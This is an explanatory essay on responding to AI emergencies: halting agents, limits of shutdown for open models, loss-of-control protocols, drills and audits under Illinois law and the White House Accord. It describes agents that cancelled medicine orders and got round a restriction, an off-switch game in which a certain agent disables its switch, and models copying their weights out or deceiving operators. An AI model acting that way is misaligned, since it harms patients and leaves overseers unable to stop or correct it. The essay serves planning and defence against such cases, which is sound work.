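The lead was right to halt the service at 3.15. The agents had got round one restriction within 41 minutes, and nobody knew how many other ways they might find. The engineers were also right not to stop after 20 clean trials. If the old version still cancelled medicines in one task out of ten, all 20 trials would be clean about 12 per cent of the time. With 300 clean trials, they could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 per cent.

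The response was fast, with the first restriction 19 minutes after the alert and the halt after 65. But the agents had already cancelled roughly 200 of the 226 orders in the six and a half hours before the alert, at about 31 an hour. Even if the engineer had halted everything the instant the alert arrived, that would have saved only about 25 orders. The review should therefore focus mostly on the alarm. An alert for any cancelled medicine would have gone off at 7.40 on Monday evening, and a rule that a pharmacist must confirm such cancellations would have prevented them.

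Zhang and colleagues recommend a blameless review, in which the participants look for the causes of a failure without trying to punish anyone. The same reasoning applies to pilots who report near misses. In this case, an engineer who didn't fear punishment might admit to dismissing a similar alert during testing the week before.

### What a shutdown can't reach

The provider in the example could halt its agents because it ran them. If it had published the weights and the hospitals had run their own copies, it could only have warned them, like the developer of the poisoned model.

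China faced a mild version of this problem in early 2026, when technology companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Zhang and colleagues report that the national computer emergency response centre warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. No company could withdraw software that people had already downloaded. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down if they found any.

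This was a reasonable response to careless use, because governments can give orders to their agencies and employers to their staff. It wouldn't stop a criminal with a downloaded model. The remaining options against such a criminal are to make the attack harder, for example by repairing the flaws it would exploit, or to cut off the rented computers running the model.

A halt can also cause harm. If 500 companies build products on one model, its developer may not know that one of those products answers a water company's emergency telephone line. In the ordering example, hospitals switched to ordering by telephone. If the wholesaler had used the same model to answer its calls, the halt would have stopped telephone orders too.

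Weng proposes keeping a simple offline version of any important system to maintain basic services, such as water and electricity, when the main system fails. Weng also wants developers to propose at least three fallbacks that use different technologies, and an outside tester to choose the best combination. Three may be too many for a small firm, but Weng is right to insist on different technologies, since two backups that run on the same model can fail for the same reason.

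Companies that build on someone else's model have to prepare for an emergency themselves. China's police inspected registered AI services in 2026, and the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau then advised that a firm can't rely on the registration of the underlying model and has to register its own service and assess its safety, according to 每经网's *生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). Inspectors could also ask what the service does when the underlying model stops.

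Authority becomes unclear once a system crosses borders. Suppose a German hospital uses an American model that runs in an Irish data centre. The hospital can disconnect itself, the developer can halt the model everywhere, and officials in three countries may believe they can give orders. Weng proposes that when any region detects an extreme risk, the authorities should be able to freeze the same function in similar systems worldwide until someone has assessed them all. It is unclear which body could order this. A false alarm would also stop hospitals and factories on every continent, so the evidence would have to be very strong, and waiting for it would use up much of the time the freeze was meant to gain.

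Switching off an AI system would not stop most secondary harms. If firms hired no school leavers for five years and then switched off their AI, they would have neither the software nor anyone trained to do the work. Responses have to begin early and take years. Weng suggests keeping some steps of each job in human hands so that the skills survive, and requiring firms that replace workers with machines to help pay for the workers' retraining. These measures would slow the damage more than reverse it, and firms would lobby against the cost. Electricity demand is a partial exception, because a grid operator can disconnect a data centre within minutes.

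### Preparing for loss of control

Shutting down an AI system matters most when humans have lost control of it, but that may also be when a shutdown is least likely to work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

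虎嗅网's article on GPT-6 Astra uses a simple game to explain why a model might resist being switched off. Suppose an agent thinks an action has a 70 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30 per cent chance of losing them 20. If it goes ahead, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. If it lets the owner check first, and the owner stops only the bad action, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. An agent that is unsure what its owner wants therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone.

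An agent that is certain the action is good expects 10 points whether it leaves its off switch alone or disables it. If it also expects the owner to stop good actions by mistake one time in 20, leaving the switch alone is worth only 9.5 points, so it does better by disabling the switch. Researchers would therefore like models to remain uncertain about their own goals. However, the game assumes that the agent's goal is to do what is best for its owner. An agent with a different goal would gain nothing from the owner's check.

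The research organisation RAND has produced some of the most practical work on responding to AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Somani and colleagues that applies emergency planning methods to loss of control and sets out protocols for detecting it, escalating it to the right people and containing it. Companies that rent out computing power would play a large part, watching their machines with help from the authorities for signs of a model copying itself without permission, and suspending its access to the hardware it needs to spread. The study assumes Western institutions, so China would have to decide which of its agencies would call the computing companies.

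The companies that own AI chips are well placed to help because a runaway model needs chips to run. They would have to act quickly, though. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry them out of a data centre in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from those machines to 100 megabits a second, the same copy takes about 22 hours. Such a limit costs little, doesn't require anyone to judge the model's intentions, and could give a night shift time to intervene before the copy is complete.

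Other researchers have recently tried to define the emergency. Apollo Research distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, and focuses on measures that people could take today. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, cover cases from a model that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers to a gradual loss of human influence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) offers a framework of indications and warnings, and lists deceiving human operators as one of the signs.

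Distinguishing between types of incident could help a duty officer decide whom to call. If an agent ignores a stop command once, the officer should call an engineer, but if a model is running on machines its developer doesn't control, the officer should call the police and the computing companies. A plan should specify this in advance. A gradual loss of influence has no clear moment when someone should make a call, so an emergency plan is probably the wrong tool for it.

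Governments also need time to prepare. Zhang and colleagues explain that, under the EU's code of practice, a developer should define at least one capability level that its models haven't reached and estimate when they might reach it. For example, an official who learns in March that a company expects its models to pass that level in the autumn can hold an emergency exercise in the summer.

### Drills, response times and audits

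An emergency plan that nobody has tested may not work. The police bureau found that the most common sham among the AI services it inspected was buying security equipment without using it and announcing rules without applying them. It warned that if a company can't prove it followed its rules, those rules may count as evidence of bad management. Chinese firms therefore have a reason to keep dated records of their drills, though they could still fake these records.

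A good drill is unannounced and sometimes takes place at night. The company plants a harmless fault and measures how long staff take to open the alert, order a response, and stop the agent's last action. The third measurement matters most because an order can take effect in one system and not in another. The drill should also include someone outside the company, such as the wholesaler in the invented incident, because their telephone number may have changed.

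A few successful drills are weak evidence that a team can handle an emergency. A team that fails one emergency in five still has about a 33 per cent chance of passing five drills in a row. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than one time in 20 would take 59 successful drills in a row. No company will hold that many full exercises a year, but it can test parts of the response separately. A computer can trigger a small stop command every day, while the directors meet twice a year to talk through a simulated disaster. Zhang and colleagues suggest basing such discussions on past incidents and near misses.

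An emergency response works only if every step works. If the alert, the telephone call, the decision and the stop command each work 95 per cent of the time, and fail independently, the response works only 81 per cent of the time.

Companies have reasons to make their own tests easy. Zhang and colleagues cite Schuett's argument that pausing development is so expensive that a developer is tempted to comply only superficially, and therefore needs internal auditors. Homewood and colleagues also want outsiders to review compliance. In the CNR report on Framework 3.0, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a similar arrangement in which a company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators recheck some cases.

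An outside auditor should test the emergency plan as well as read it. The auditor could choose the night of the drill, watch the engineer give the stop command, and check the logs for anything the agent did afterwards. The auditor could also pick an old alert at random and ask who dealt with it, which is much harder for a company to prepare for than a document review.

### Illinois and the White House Accord

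Illinois is the first American state to require such audits by law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the state's governor signed the law in July 2026, and large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, so these developers have a year to prepare. At the present pace, they may well release several generations of models in that year without an audit under the law.

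The federal government is moving faster, with voluntary commitments. President Trump and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

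Speed is the best argument for the accord. The accord allows 93 days from signing to the deadline for hiring auditors, while Illinois allows about a year and a half from the signing of its law to the first year of audits. A voluntary scheme is also easier to correct. If the first auditors find they have been measuring the wrong things, the companies can change the method in a week, whereas a legislature may need a year. Zhang and colleagues note Karnofsky's argument that voluntary policies can serve as a trial for later rules.

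The record of such promises is poor, however, and the Seoul commitments are not the only example. In December 2024, seventeen companies in China signed commitments that included testing their models before release. Concordia AI later surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published the results of their risk evaluations. Some of the others may have run the tests without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly did, but outsiders can't tell which ones did.

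Under the accord, companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors will have no common standard to apply. A company could use that month to choose a lenient auditor, or to agree on a narrow contract that leaves out internal models. The company also pays the auditor, which is normal in accounting and has caused trouble there.

Having both voluntary audits and the Illinois law is better than having either alone, because the audits can start now and the law will still apply if a company loses interest. Much depends on whether the auditors publish what they find. They could start with a small test in which an auditor asks the duty engineer to stop a working agent, on a night the company didn't choose, and publishes how many minutes it took.
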